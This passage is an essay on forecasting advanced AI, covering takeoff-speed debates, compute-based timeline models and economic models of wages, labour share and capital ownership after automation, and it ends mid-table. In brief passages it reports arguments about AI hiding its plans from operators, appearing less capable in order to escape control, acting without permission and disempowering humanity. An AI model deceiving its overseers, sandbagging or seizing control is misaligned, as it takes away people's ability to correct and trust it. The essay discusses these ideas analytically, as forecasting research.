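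Traffic is a modest real example. Once roads became busy, one could have foreseen that each country would settle on one side of the road and find it hard to change, but not that Britain would choose the left and France the right. Even this was only a tendency, since Sweden switched sides in 1967. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that AI could preserve a wide variety of values. The wider the variety, the less one can infer from the possibility of lock-in about which values will survive. That would depend on who controls the most capable AI systems in the years before lock-in and how far behind their rivals are.

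## How fast and slow takeoff change what can be known in advance

A lead in AI before lock-in matters more the faster AI is improving. If progress is slow, a rival six months behind has slightly worse machines, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that if progress is fast enough, six months could mean a lead of centuries in weapons technology. The speed of progress also determines how many intermediate capabilities forecasters will see before the strongest systems arrive and how long they will have to learn from them. Forecasters face difficulties whether they speculate now because they expect a fast takeoff or wait because they expect a slow one.

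### Why weaker systems might do little

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky responded to Christiano's case for slow takeoff. He agreed that a slightly worse system would come before the decisive one, but denied that it would do much. His example was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium. An hour before the pile went critical, it was nearly critical but produced hardly any power.

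The physics is simple enough to show why. Suppose each neutron in the pile leads on average to *k* neutrons in the next generation. If *k* is below 1 the chain dies out, and one starting neutron produces in total

$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

neutrons. With *k* at 0.99 that comes to 100. With *k* at 1.01 the thousandth generation alone contains about 21,000, and the number is still growing. A difference of 2% in the pile separates almost no effect from an enormous one.

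Yudkowsky gave several reasons why AI might behave like this. An earlier system can have nearly all the ideas of a later one but little of its ability. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added little to existing techniques but still broke the trend in Go performance. The world that AI acts on also has thresholds. An AI that could hide 95% of its plans from its operators would expect them to catch it and would do nothing, but one that could hide everything might act. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval takes months. Finally, an AI good enough to build a better AI might set off an intelligence explosion.

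He therefore expected the world economy to keep growing at around 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone, with no period of spectacular growth first. He did not insist on any one story. He wanted to show that similar technology need not have similar effects, and the examples are enough to show that.

The nuclear example supports the fast view less well as an argument about forecasting. Enrico Fermi's team counted neutrons as they stacked each layer of the Chicago pile, and they predicted that it would go critical at about the 57th layer because 1/(1 − *k*) rises predictably as *k* approaches 1. A nearly critical pile was useless for generating electricity, but physicists could learn from it most of what they needed to estimate when the next step would come. They knew from theory which quantity to measure, and AI researchers have no theory as good. So on the fast view, researchers may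 learn little from milestones mainly because nobody knows how to interpret them.

In a fast takeoff, forecasters could learn a great deal from intermediate capabilities, but too late to act on it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a takeoff lasting minutes or days would leave people no time to deliberate, and that humanity's fate would depend on preparations already in place. Any human response would have to be very simple or planned beforehand.

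### Why weaker systems might transform the world first

Hanson had argued the other side against Yudkowsky in 2008. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account on Astral Codex Ten, Hanson expected AI to arrive as industry did, with gears leading to steam engines and steam engines to railways, and no single moment of industrialisation. He reasoned that progress across a broad technology rarely comes in a few large pieces. If a thousand tools contribute equally to an economy and one becomes ten times better, the total rises by less than 1%.

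This argument holds only if intelligence resembles a large box of tools. Yudkowsky thinks it has a compact core that works across many domains, so one discovery could improve performance in all of them. General-purpose AI models count somewhat against Hanson's picture, because the same network can write software, prove theorems and translate. But developers reached this point over many releases, each a bit better than the last, which is roughly what Hanson would have expected.

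Christiano argued that takeoff would be gradual. Before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, he reasoned, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that speeds up growth and adds to military power almost as much, so the world will be very strange before the strongest systems exist. World output now takes about 25 years to double. His test for a gradual takeoff was whether output would double within four years before it first doubled within one. He expected takeoff to pass this test, and he also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

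The argument depends mostly on its second step, which Yudkowsky disputed by pointing out that chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but have far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could suddenly make their descendants much better at both. AI developers, he argued, do try to make their systems useful, so they will usually have already made any easy change that would make a product ten times better. He similarly argued that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it.

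That explains why chimpanzees are a poor guide, but it doesn't establish that AI progress will be smooth. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano treated smoothness as the default and then only had to explain away the known exception. Even a smooth transition might be too quick to help. The account on Astral Codex Ten notes that the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans are a small part of the 500 million since animal life diversified. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year, hardly long enough for a chimpanzee-level AI to double anybody's output.

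Both men had many other precedents to choose from, such as Bitcoin and AlphaGo for sudden change and ships and chess programs for gradual change, so any list of precedents mostly reflects who chose them. Their views were also closer than the labels "fast" and "slow" suggest. In a comment on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, Christiano wrote that he had originally given fast takeoff a 30% chance by his own test and had since moved to between 40% and 50%. Nearly all of that probability was for cases close to the boundary between fast and slow, and he gave less than 10% to powerful AI appearing almost out of nowhere.

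### What each view lets a forecaster know

If takeoff is fast, the society in which the decisive AI system appears will be much like the present one. This helps early forecasters, who already know which governments and companies will be making the decisions. They may also have few things to predict, because if one system ends up far stronger than everything else, the outcome depends largely on its goals and on who controls it. Forecasters can describe what would follow from each of several possible goals long before anyone builds the system, but they can't examine its actual goals in advance or learn much about them from weaker systems.

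If takeoff is slow, a forecaster can expect a lot of evidence along the way. Engineers can test AI systems slightly below human ability, and politicians can see how voters react when those systems replace workers. But anyone forecasting the final result today has to predict several transformed societies in sequence, each of which will change the laws, fortunes and alliances that shape the next, with no single actor in control.

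A small model shows how quickly foresight can wear out. Suppose either a few owners or everyone receives the income from machines, and each upheaval has a 20% chance of switching society from one arrangement to the other. A forecaster who knows the present arrangement and bets that it will hold is right 80% of the time after one upheaval. After four, the probability is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + 0.6^4\right) \approx 0.56$$

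which is barely better than a coin toss. Someone who waits for three upheavals to pass and then makes the same bet is back at 80%. In a fast takeoff there may be only one upheaval to see through, but it could easily be violent enough to have a 50% chance of reversing the arrangement, and then knowing the present is no help at all.

| | What helps early speculation | What hurts it |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | Better evidence may come too late to use. The starting point is a familiar society, and the outcome may depend on a few things, such as the first system's goals. | Weaker systems give little evidence about the decisive one, so nobody can check the speculation in time to correct it. |
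| **Slow takeoff** | Decisions made early affect who has money and power at later stages. | The forecaster must see through several transformed societies, while later forecasters will know more and may still have time to act. |

The table's lower row assumes that people use the evidence they get. Yudkowsky doubted this, pointing out that even though Covid came in fairly predictable waves, governments let drug regulators continue at their leisurely pace and did not rush to build vaccine factories. Forecasters can therefore learn a great deal from milestones even if governments do not act on them.

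### Davidson's model and its successors

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, Davidson tried to estimate the speed of takeoff by calculation rather than analogy. He measured takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. "Readily" meant that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them. Davidson acknowledged that the 20% starting point was fairly arbitrary. He thought that 5% might reflect a single success such as self-driving cars, and that by 50% the transformation might already have happened.

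The method is to divide a distance by a speed. For the distance, Davidson guessed that AI able to do every cognitive task would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute in training as AI able to do a fifth of them, though he found anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. The speed is the growth rate of effective compute, which is the sum of the growth rates of spending, of hardware performance per dollar and of the efficiency of algorithms. With human investment alone he estimated an average of half a factor of ten a year:

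$$\frac{\log_{10} 10{,}000}{0.5} = \frac{4}{0.5} = 8 \text{ years}$$

A fuller simulation of the bottlenecks raised this to about 12 years. Adding the work that partly automated research would contribute lowered it to about five. When he ran the model many times with uncertain inputs, the median was about three. The median was lower partly because, if fully capable AI turns out to be easy to train, it cannot be very far from what already exists.

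Assuming such AI arrives by 2100, Davidson's own odds were about 25% for a takeoff of less than one year, 50% for less than three years and 80% for less than ten. These odds depended heavily on how hard the final system is to train. If it needed 100,000 times less compute than he thought most likely, they rose to roughly 40%, 70% and 90%.

These are forecasts about capability. Davidson listed things his model could predict, such as when output would be growing at 30% a year, and things it could not, such as when AI would be superhuman at persuasion or would understand its own situation. The second group probably matters more to someone who wants to know what society will be like.

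The figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson's model, with the settings he chose, predicted fully capable AI in 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports this prediction and notes that compute and algorithms have improved faster than he assumed. With newer data, the same Davidson model points to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a related model from the research group Epoch AI, gives 2034.

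The AI Futures Project built a successor to Davidson's model that measures takeoff from the Automated Coder milestone to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, gave a 30% chance that this would take less than a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. His estimates are similar to Davidson's, but the two takeoffs have different start and end points. Davidson's ended when AI matched human professionals, and he expected superintelligence to take up to another year.

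The newer model pays most attention to research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Once AI writes all the code, a company's progress is limited by the computing power it has for experiments, and better taste gets more out of each one. Suppose the first doubling of AI's contribution to the speed of research takes time *T*, and each doubling takes *b* times as long as the one before. Then *n* doublings take

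$$T\,\frac{1-b^n}{1-b}$$

Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes *b* times as long as the one before. If *b* is 0.7, ten doublings take about 19 months. If *b* is 1.2, they take about 13 years. The model's median for *b*, counting only improvements in taste, was 1.2, but in 38% of simulations the doublings got faster, and in 17% *b* was below 0.7. The model calculates *b* from rough estimates of how quickly AI's taste improves, how much better the best researchers are than typical ones, and how fast good ideas become harder to find, so modest errors in these estimates can change the forecast from a slow takeoff to a fast one.

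In December 2025, Kokotajlo did not expect much evidence about takeoff speeds within a year, and thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more for the time being. He had some reason to think so. His group had recently moved its forecast for automated coding three to five years later, mainly because it had improved how it modelled automated research, and less because of new data.

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of its own AI models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November below 4%. They now think that AI able to replace the best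 human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. In Davidson's newer and much simpler model, superintelligence arrives in about a year if better software alone can sustain the feedback.

Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate that prompted this debate. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and that the company then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. There are also serious arguments against expecting a fast takeoff. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes a model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas in which ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, so each unit of progress takes more effort than the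 last. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work inside OpenAI and Google than benchmark trends imply. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

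The experts still disagree by more than a decade, but some of them have already changed their views on takeoff because of the METR estimate. On the strictest version of the fast view, there should have been no informative warning. But if Lifland and his colleagues are right, this one came about a year before AI systems take over AI research, which gives governments very little time to act on it.

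Christiano's position has changed as well. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published in November 2026, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) quotes him as saying that progress has been far faster than he anticipated and that there is very little chance of a transition that looks smooth. If superintelligence came that soon and world output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast by his own test, because output is growing nowhere near the 19% a year that a four-year doubling requires. His argument about precursors would still have been largely correct, since weaker systems that do valuable work have come first, but those systems would not have had time to transform the economy.

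### Gradual progress that looks sudden

Economic output does not always track AI capability, even when AI improves at a steady rate, as with the AI sector whose output quadrupled every year. In his comment, Christiano considered a slightly slower case, in which AI is a perfect substitute for human work and its output triples each year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from equal to human output to three times as much. Four years before that year begins, AI produces about an eightieth as much as humans, so AI growth alone nearly doubles world output over those four years. Growth of even 3% a year in the rest of the economy takes it well past double. Because this four-year doubling is complete before the one-year doubling begins, tripling counts as a slow takeoff while quadrupling counts as a fast one, though the two would seem much the same to someone living through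 them.

Christiano expected several features of the economy to make the change more gradual. People and AI systems often produce more together than either would alone, and new computers and factories take time to build. Other features hold AI's effects back and then release them, so output at first stays near its old trend while capability rises. A company may use its best AI to develop better AI instead of selling it, and regulators may keep capable systems off the roads or out of hospitals. Yudkowsky added that an AI planning to escape human control would have a reason to look less capable than it was.

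Davidson distinguished takeoff in AI capabilities from takeoff in AI's impact on society. He thought AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, but that people would take about ten years to hand over nearly all the work, provided the systems did what people wanted. If they didn't, the impact could come faster than the capabilities had, because the systems would act without permission. He gave roughly a 15% chance that AI would become able to disempower humanity while it was still adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy.

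World output is a poor milestone for anyone who needs a warning. Cotra suggests watching physical technology instead, by estimating how many years' worth of progress, at the old human pace, are made each calendar year in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. In her fast scenario, this measure, like world output, stays fairly flat until AI is vastly superhuman, and then centuries of progress arrive within months or even days. In her slow scenario, AI must automate chip factories and the rest of its physical supply chain before the feedback becomes strong, so people see changes in the physical world first. The measure could help distinguish the two scenarios, but it would give almost no warning in a fast takeoff.

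Signs inside AI companies come earlier. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two of these to their model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, how much AI speeds up software engineers and how much revenue AI companies earn. They had relied on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, but could not say what length, if any, would amount to fully automated coding. Even good signs can conflict. Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled in speed. Someone following only revenue in November 2026 would have been calmer than someone who had read METR's estimate.

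### Which capabilities arrive first

Two takeoffs of the same length can produce different societies if AI gains its abilities in a different order. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes three possible routes. In the first, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement, and superintelligence appears in a world much like today's. In the second, AI drives growth across the economy for years, some people become trillionaires while many others lose their jobs, and rapid self-improvement begins only later. In the third, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, so by the time the most capable systems arrive, people who use AI well understand their situation far better than anyone does now. People might also be misled far more thoroughly than they are now if the systems they rely on are manipulative.

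Forethought thinks the first route gets too much attention, partly because it is easier to picture than a world that has already changed a lot. It argues that technologies seldom jump and that AI in 2025 already looked close to being able to transform some fields. It also argues that people today can predict the earliest transformations better than later ones, and that nobody else will be able to influence those early ones. These arguments are reasonable, but the evidence from Anthropic has since made the first route look more likely than it did in December 2025.

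The order in which AI automates tasks may be partly predictable. Davidson expected AI to do well first at tasks that are short, have plenty of training data, and have answers that are easier to check than to find, which fits its early strength in mathematics and programming. The same reasoning led him to expect that AI research would be automated before the wider economy. He thought AI might already be doing most tasks in AI research by the time it could do a fifth of all cognitive tasks. Christiano reasons similarly. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he told an audience that AI's advances in mathematics in October 2026 had surpassed those of the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power for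 experiments.

The order in which capabilities arrive also matters within AI research. If an AI codes very well but chooses experiments badly, human researchers stay in charge, and computing power is the main limit on their work. If good research taste arrives at the same time as the coding ability, the humans may be unnecessary within months. Lifland's model treats the size of the gap between these two skills as one of the main influences on how long takeoff lasts, so the order of capabilities and the speed of takeoff are linked.

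Developers and governments can also change the order in which AI capabilities arrive. Forethought suggests speeding up AI that helps people coordinate or make other AI systems safe, so that it arrives before self-improvement becomes rapid. A forecast that rapid self-improvement will come first could therefore turn out false because people acted on it.

Whether Freeman's claim about the owners of robots holds could depend on which work AI takes over first. If AI takes over office and factory work over many years before it takes over AI research, displaced workers will still have votes, and they may use them to tax the owners or to buy shares in the machines through public funds. If AI takes over AI research first, a few companies could have far more capable systems than anyone else while most people are still in their old jobs and see little reason to object.

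## Economic models of a society with advanced AI

Economists who write about advanced AI often skip the question of which work it takes over first. They assume that a technology exists, apply standard theory about wages, prices and investment, and work out what kind of society would follow. Freeman reasoned this way about a robot that could do a worker's job for the same pay. The results are conditional forecasts, and a reader who doubts a conclusion can usually find the assumption that produced it. But anything an economist leaves out of the model, such as elections or wars, in effect stays as it is now.

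### A society of copied minds

Hanson applied the method at book length in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumed that engineers will learn to scan a human brain in enough detail to run it on a computer before anyone builds human-level AI in another way. He called the resulting mind an em, short for emulation, and used standard results from economics, physics and other fields to describe how ems would live. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he said the world would look like this, "at least for a while", if ems were the first cheap human-level AI.

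The argument about wages takes four steps:

1. A company can copy a trained em for the price of the hardware and energy it runs on.
2. As long as an em earns more than that, somebody can profit by making another copy.
3. The copies compete for work, which pushes wages down.
4. Copying therefore continues until wages barely cover the cost of running an em.

Human workers are much harder to multiply than ems (emulations of scanned human brains), because raising and training a person takes about twenty years. Companies would copy the best workers. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson imagines that all ems descend from about 1,000 scanned people, each copied billions of times or more.

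Humans could not live on such wages, so they would all have to retire. Hanson expects them to be rich as a group, because they would own investments in a very fast-growing economy, but anyone who owned no investments when ems arrived would have neither wages nor dividends. A critic writing for Econlib (2016) thought it bizarre that the book calls people in comfortable retirement marginalised, but that objection does not apply to people without investments.

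Hanson bases his growth forecast on history. In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), he notes that growth became more than a hundred times faster when farming replaced foraging, and again when industry replaced farming. Another hundredfold increase would make an economy that doubles every 15 years double in less than two months, but two earlier increases are very little evidence about the size of a third.

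He also expects most activity to concentrate in a few dense cities, partly because abundant labour raises the return on capital and ems hardly need to commute. A typical em would also think 1,000 times faster than a human, so distant messages would seem slow to arrive, as they would for Vinge's fast minds.

The forecasts of working life are even more specific. In *The Age of Em*, employers copy whole teams at once, and most ems are temporary copies that exist for one short task. Most ems have a subjective age of 50 or more, the age range in which Hanson expects productivity to peak.

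Language models came before brain emulations, and building them did not require scanning a brain. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016) had already identified the assumptions that human-level intelligence is hard to understand as the most uncertain in Hanson's book. Hanson may have been right that intelligence is hard to understand, but developers found that they could train capable systems without understanding it very well.

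The forecasts about age and ancestry depend on ems being copies of particular people, so they now have little value. The wage argument depends only on companies being able to copy workers cheaply, so it also applies to other kinds of AI. Companies already start many copies of a language model for one job and shut them down when the job is finished, much as Hanson expected with ems. The main difference is that an em earns a wage, however low, whereas an AI system's earnings go to its owner.

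### How one number decides labour's share

The income of owners matters much more if machines do most of the work. Economists often describe output *Y* as a combination of capital *K*, which includes machines and software, and labour *L*:

$$Y = \left(aK^{\rho} + (1-a)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here *a* is the weight of capital, and *ρ* describes how easily capital can replace labour. Economists usually convert *ρ* into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − *ρ*). If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital, firms use about σ% more capital per worker.

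Suppose that competition makes firms pay workers and owners what one more unit of labour or capital would add to output. Labour's share of income is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + \frac{a}{1-a}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\rho}}$$

In an economy with *a* = 0.4 and one unit of capital per worker, labour receives 60% of income. The table shows the results for two values of σ if AI and robots raise capital per worker a hundredfold.

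| After a hundredfold rise in capital per worker | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | 83% | 37% |
| Output compared with the start | 3.6 times | 10.6 times |
| Wages compared with the start | 4.9 times | 6.6 times |
| Owners' total income compared with the start | 1.6 times | 16.7 times |

A fairly small change in σ reverses the forecast for labour's share. If σ is below 1, workers become the scarce input and their share rises. If it is above 1, machines stay useful even without enough workers to operate them, so the share going to their owners rises. Wages rise in both cases, and they rise more when labour's share falls, because output grows much more. A collapse in labour's share therefore does not imply that workers will become poorer.

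Past data suggest that σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is below 1. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is not highly substitutable for labour, at least in the United States. Trammell and Patel give the example of hammers, which lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them. But those studies measured machines that needed people to run them, and Trammell and Patel expect sufficiently advanced AI and robots to push σ above 1.

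Data about hammers or lorries cannot settle whether they are right. Economists would need to observe firms using AI systems that can replace workers across many jobs, so they can estimate σ only once intermediate capabilities exist. In Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, Trammell discusses how to measure whether capital is becoming self-replicating, meaning that machines can make more machines without human labour. Economists might learn the direction of the forecast from such measurements, as well as its size.

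### GATE and the tasks that remain

The formula above treats AI as additional ordinary capital, but automation usually takes over some tasks and leaves others to people. Epoch AI included this partial automation in *GATE* (2025), its model of AI and the world economy. In the model, spending on chips and research raises effective compute, which lets AI do a larger share of work tasks and lets companies run more AI workers on each. Output rises, and part of it pays for more AI.

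*GATE* combines tasks with a similar formula, except that *ρ* now describes how well one task can replace another. Its default value is −0.65, so more of one task is a poor substitute for too little of another. A hospital with unlimited help with paperwork still needs nurses. To see how much this matters, suppose AI can do a fraction *f* of all tasks in unlimited quantity, and everyone moves to the remaining ones. The economy's effective labour force, compared with having no AI, is then

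$$(1-f)^{(1-\rho)/\rho}$$

With the default *ρ*, automating 30% of tasks multiplies effective labour by about 2.5, automating half by 5.8, and automating 90% by about 345. The remaining tasks hold the economy back severely at first, but much less once few are left. If displaced workers could not change tasks, automating the first 30% would multiply effective labour by only 1.7.

Even a 2.5-fold increase in effective labour means very fast growth if it happens quickly. Over five years, it amounts to 20% a year, but over 25 years the rate is less than 4%. Forecasting economic growth therefore requires estimating the speed of automation as well as its extent.

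In *GATE*, automation is fast because investment is enormous. An imaginary planner, who by default knows how automation will unfold, chooses all investment to benefit a typical household over the long run. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that this planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate project. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so automating their work even slightly sooner is worth a great deal to the planner. With the default settings, economic growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks.

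Potlogea and Ho thought the model's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 was extremely unlikely. They tried to make its forecasts less extreme by assuming that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, that investors doubt whether full automation is possible, and that displaced workers cannot change tasks. Forecast growth still reached 12% a year by the time AI could do 40% of tasks. They concluded that people should not be confident either way about whether explosive growth will happen.

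That conclusion is sensible, but the simulations support it only weakly. Actual investment in 2025 was far below $25 trillion, and Potlogea and Ho could not say which of several possible reasons explained most of the gap. The same planner determines investment in later years, so the later growth rates are doubtful too. Epoch AI warns in its documentation that the outputs depend on the model's assumptions and are not Epoch AI's forecasts. The default setting requires 10^36.5 operations of effective compute to train AI that can do every task, but the plausible range runs from 10^33 to 10^41, a factor of 100 million.

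The model also keeps technology outside AI constant, so AI cannot speed up research in medicine or energy, which may make its growth forecasts too low. It leaves out shortages of training data and the difference between physical and mental work, and either could make automation slower than the model predicts. It has no wages, competing companies or new kinds of jobs. It has only one representative household, so it cannot show a gap between people who own machines and people who don't.

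### Wages after full automation

Pascual Restrepo, an economist who advises Anthropic, models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and he assumes that the supply of compute grows without limit.

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck. Live entertainment may be supplementary, since the economy could keep growing with a fixed number of musicians and without a ruinous rise in ticket prices. He shows that AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, although people may still do some of it too. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human, because there are better uses for the compute.

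If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run has a very simple form:

$$Y = A\,(Q + H)$$

Here *Q* is the economy's compute, *H* is the compute it would take to replace all workers, and *A* is the output from each unit of compute. People and computers no longer make each other more productive, so total output is the sum of their contributions. A worker earns the value of the compute she saves. If an AI accountant costs $40 an hour to run, a human accountant who does the same work can earn at most $40 an hour. Workers in supplementary jobs face a similar ceiling, since employers would automate those jobs if wages rose too far.

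Labour's share is then *H*/(*Q* + *H*), which approaches zero as compute grows, though this could take a long time. Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. On those figures, the world's computers are equivalent to 1,000 to 100,000 brains. To match eight billion brains, capacity would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8-million-fold. If it doubled every year, that would take about 16 to 23 years, and labour would still receive half of all income then. A forecaster can therefore accept that labour's share will approach zero and still have little idea whether this will happen soon enough to affect anyone now working.

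Surprisingly, total wages in the model end up at least as high as they were before any automation. Restrepo proves this by imagining that some workers move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they could earn more there than in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output. But a competitive economy already maximizes output, so they must earn at least as much in the AI economy as they would in the zone.

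The proof requires that people and compute be the only scarce resources. Farmers in a zone without AI would need land, and a company that wanted it for solar panels might outbid them. Restrepo acknowledges this problem but thinks it is limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that the combined income from wages and land would still rise. Workers who own no land might not benefit from that rise.

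In *Discussion*, a published reply, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also question the result for other reasons. The result compares full automation with no automation, whereas workers today would start from partial automation and could lose from the move to full automation. They note that wages have fallen in the past when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. They also point out that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to stop workers receiving what their work is worth, and that some customers want a human to do the work, as sports fans do, however much compute a company uses.

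Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. They acknowledge that chips designed for parallel computing kept improving for longer and that better algorithms can partly make up for slower hardware. They also cite a study of computer vision tasks that AI could already do, which found that people would remain cheaper for some of this work for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. This is evidence against reaching the endpoint quickly, but it doesn't show that the endpoint is wrong.

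Restrepo also describes two extreme routes to full automation. If compute is scarce, companies automate each task only when they have enough compute to make it worthwhile, and wages change gradually. If companies are instead waiting for better algorithms, a discovery can suddenly cut a profession's wages, especially when AI takes over the last task its members could still move into. Meanwhile, workers whose jobs AI cannot yet do may earn far more than before. Both routes can lead to the same final wages, but governments would need to prepare for them differently. Forecasters could get some evidence of which route is more likely by checking whether companies are short of compute or of AI systems that can do the work.

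### Who would own the machines

If labour's share of income falls towards zero, most people's income will depend on what they own or what governments give them. The economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit, because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns, unless governments redistribute wealth or a shock such as a large war destroys fortunes. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because accumulating capital lowered the returns to owners and raised wages. They expect full automation to end this effect.

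American incomes already have a Gini coefficient of 0.42 and American wealth 0.75, on a scale where 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 means that one person has everything. The richest 1% of households hold 54% of the publicly traded shares that households own, and 42% of Americans own no shares. Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality could settle at a Gini of about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

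In practice some people will save more or find better investments. Suppose one family's capital grows by 30% a year and another's by 25%. The ratio of their fortunes rises by 4% a year, and after a century it is fifty times what it was. By this reasoning, Freeman's recommendation that workers own shares would help at first but would not keep wealth evenly spread, because workers who spent their dividends would fall steadily further behind people who reinvested them.

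Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop extreme inequality. The tax would have to be global because investors could shift capital between countries very quickly. If one of two equally rich countries raised its tax and all new investment went to the other, the other would have twice as much capital as the first after about a decade at 5% interest, or in less than a year at 100%.

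In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) separates the claim about labour's share from the claim about the tax. This is useful because the tax does not follow from the fall in labour's share. Trammell and Patel themselves acknowledge that a tax on consumption could also equalise incomes after tax. They prefer to tax capital partly because they want to spread ownership and power as well as income.

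Some writers worry about who would hold power even if everyone had a comfortable income. Today money is a poor substitute for talent. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, started two years before SpaceX and had much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX overtook it. If anyone with enough money could run thousands of copies of the best AI engineer, talented newcomers without money would lose their main advantage. Governments would also have less reason to care about citizens if they no longer needed them as workers or soldiers.

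Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They argue that redistribution should become easier while democracy lasts, because governments will no longer have to let people keep much of their income to encourage work. They also suggest that people might keep some power because they could still do serious damage, for example with biological weapons. In a comment on the essay, Jan Kulveit replied that such weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state run by machines, and that if the threat did work, states would have a reason to want fewer people free to make it. Kulveit's reply is convincing, and a political system that depended on threats of mass murder would be bad in any case.

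A more basic objection is that human owners may not keep their property. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi complains that the key assumptions in these debates often go unstated and are sometimes absurd. Kulveit expects AI systems to end up owning the capital because they will understand new kinds of investment much better than people do, and he thinks the human share could fall to roughly zero. In *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, Dickens (2026) finds it implausible that shareholders' rights would survive AGI. He argues that expecting institutions to stay the same is also a prediction, and that nobody has yet described a world after AGI in which current law still applies.

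These objections weaken the long-range forecast much more than the short-range one. Courts and stock exchanges could easily outlast the first few years of automation, especially in a slow takeoff, but the fifty-fold gap between the two families takes a century to develop. If there were a 2% chance each year of a revolution, a confiscation or a loss of control over AI, the chance of getting through a century without one would be about 13%. Trammell and Patel recognise that their result depends on such shocks stopping, and suggest that AI might make the world stable enough to stop them. They present their essay as an account of what follows from Piketty's model, so using it as a prediction requires a separate forecast about law and politics.

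### Results that survive a change of model

In both Hanson's and Restrepo's accounts, nobody can earn more for long than it costs to have a machine do the same work. They disagree about whether people could live on that amount. In Restrepo's model they can, at least on average, because only people and compute are scarce. If land or energy were also scarce, human wages could fall much closer to Hanson's forecast.

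The models cannot settle whether growth would explode. Restrepo lets AI do scientific research and finds that output grows faster than compute but at a steady rate. If compute grows at rate *g*, output eventually grows at

$$g\left(1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\right)$$

where *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With *g* at 30% a year and *β* at 2, that is 45% a year. But he assumes a fixed growth rate for compute, so faster growth in output never leads to faster growth in chip production. *GATE* has that feedback but leaves out AI's effect on research in other fields. Its documentation of its own limits explains that including this effect would often make growth accelerate without bound, which the model could not handle. Each model therefore lacks one of the two feedbacks that could together produce an explosion.

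| Result | Model | What it depends on |
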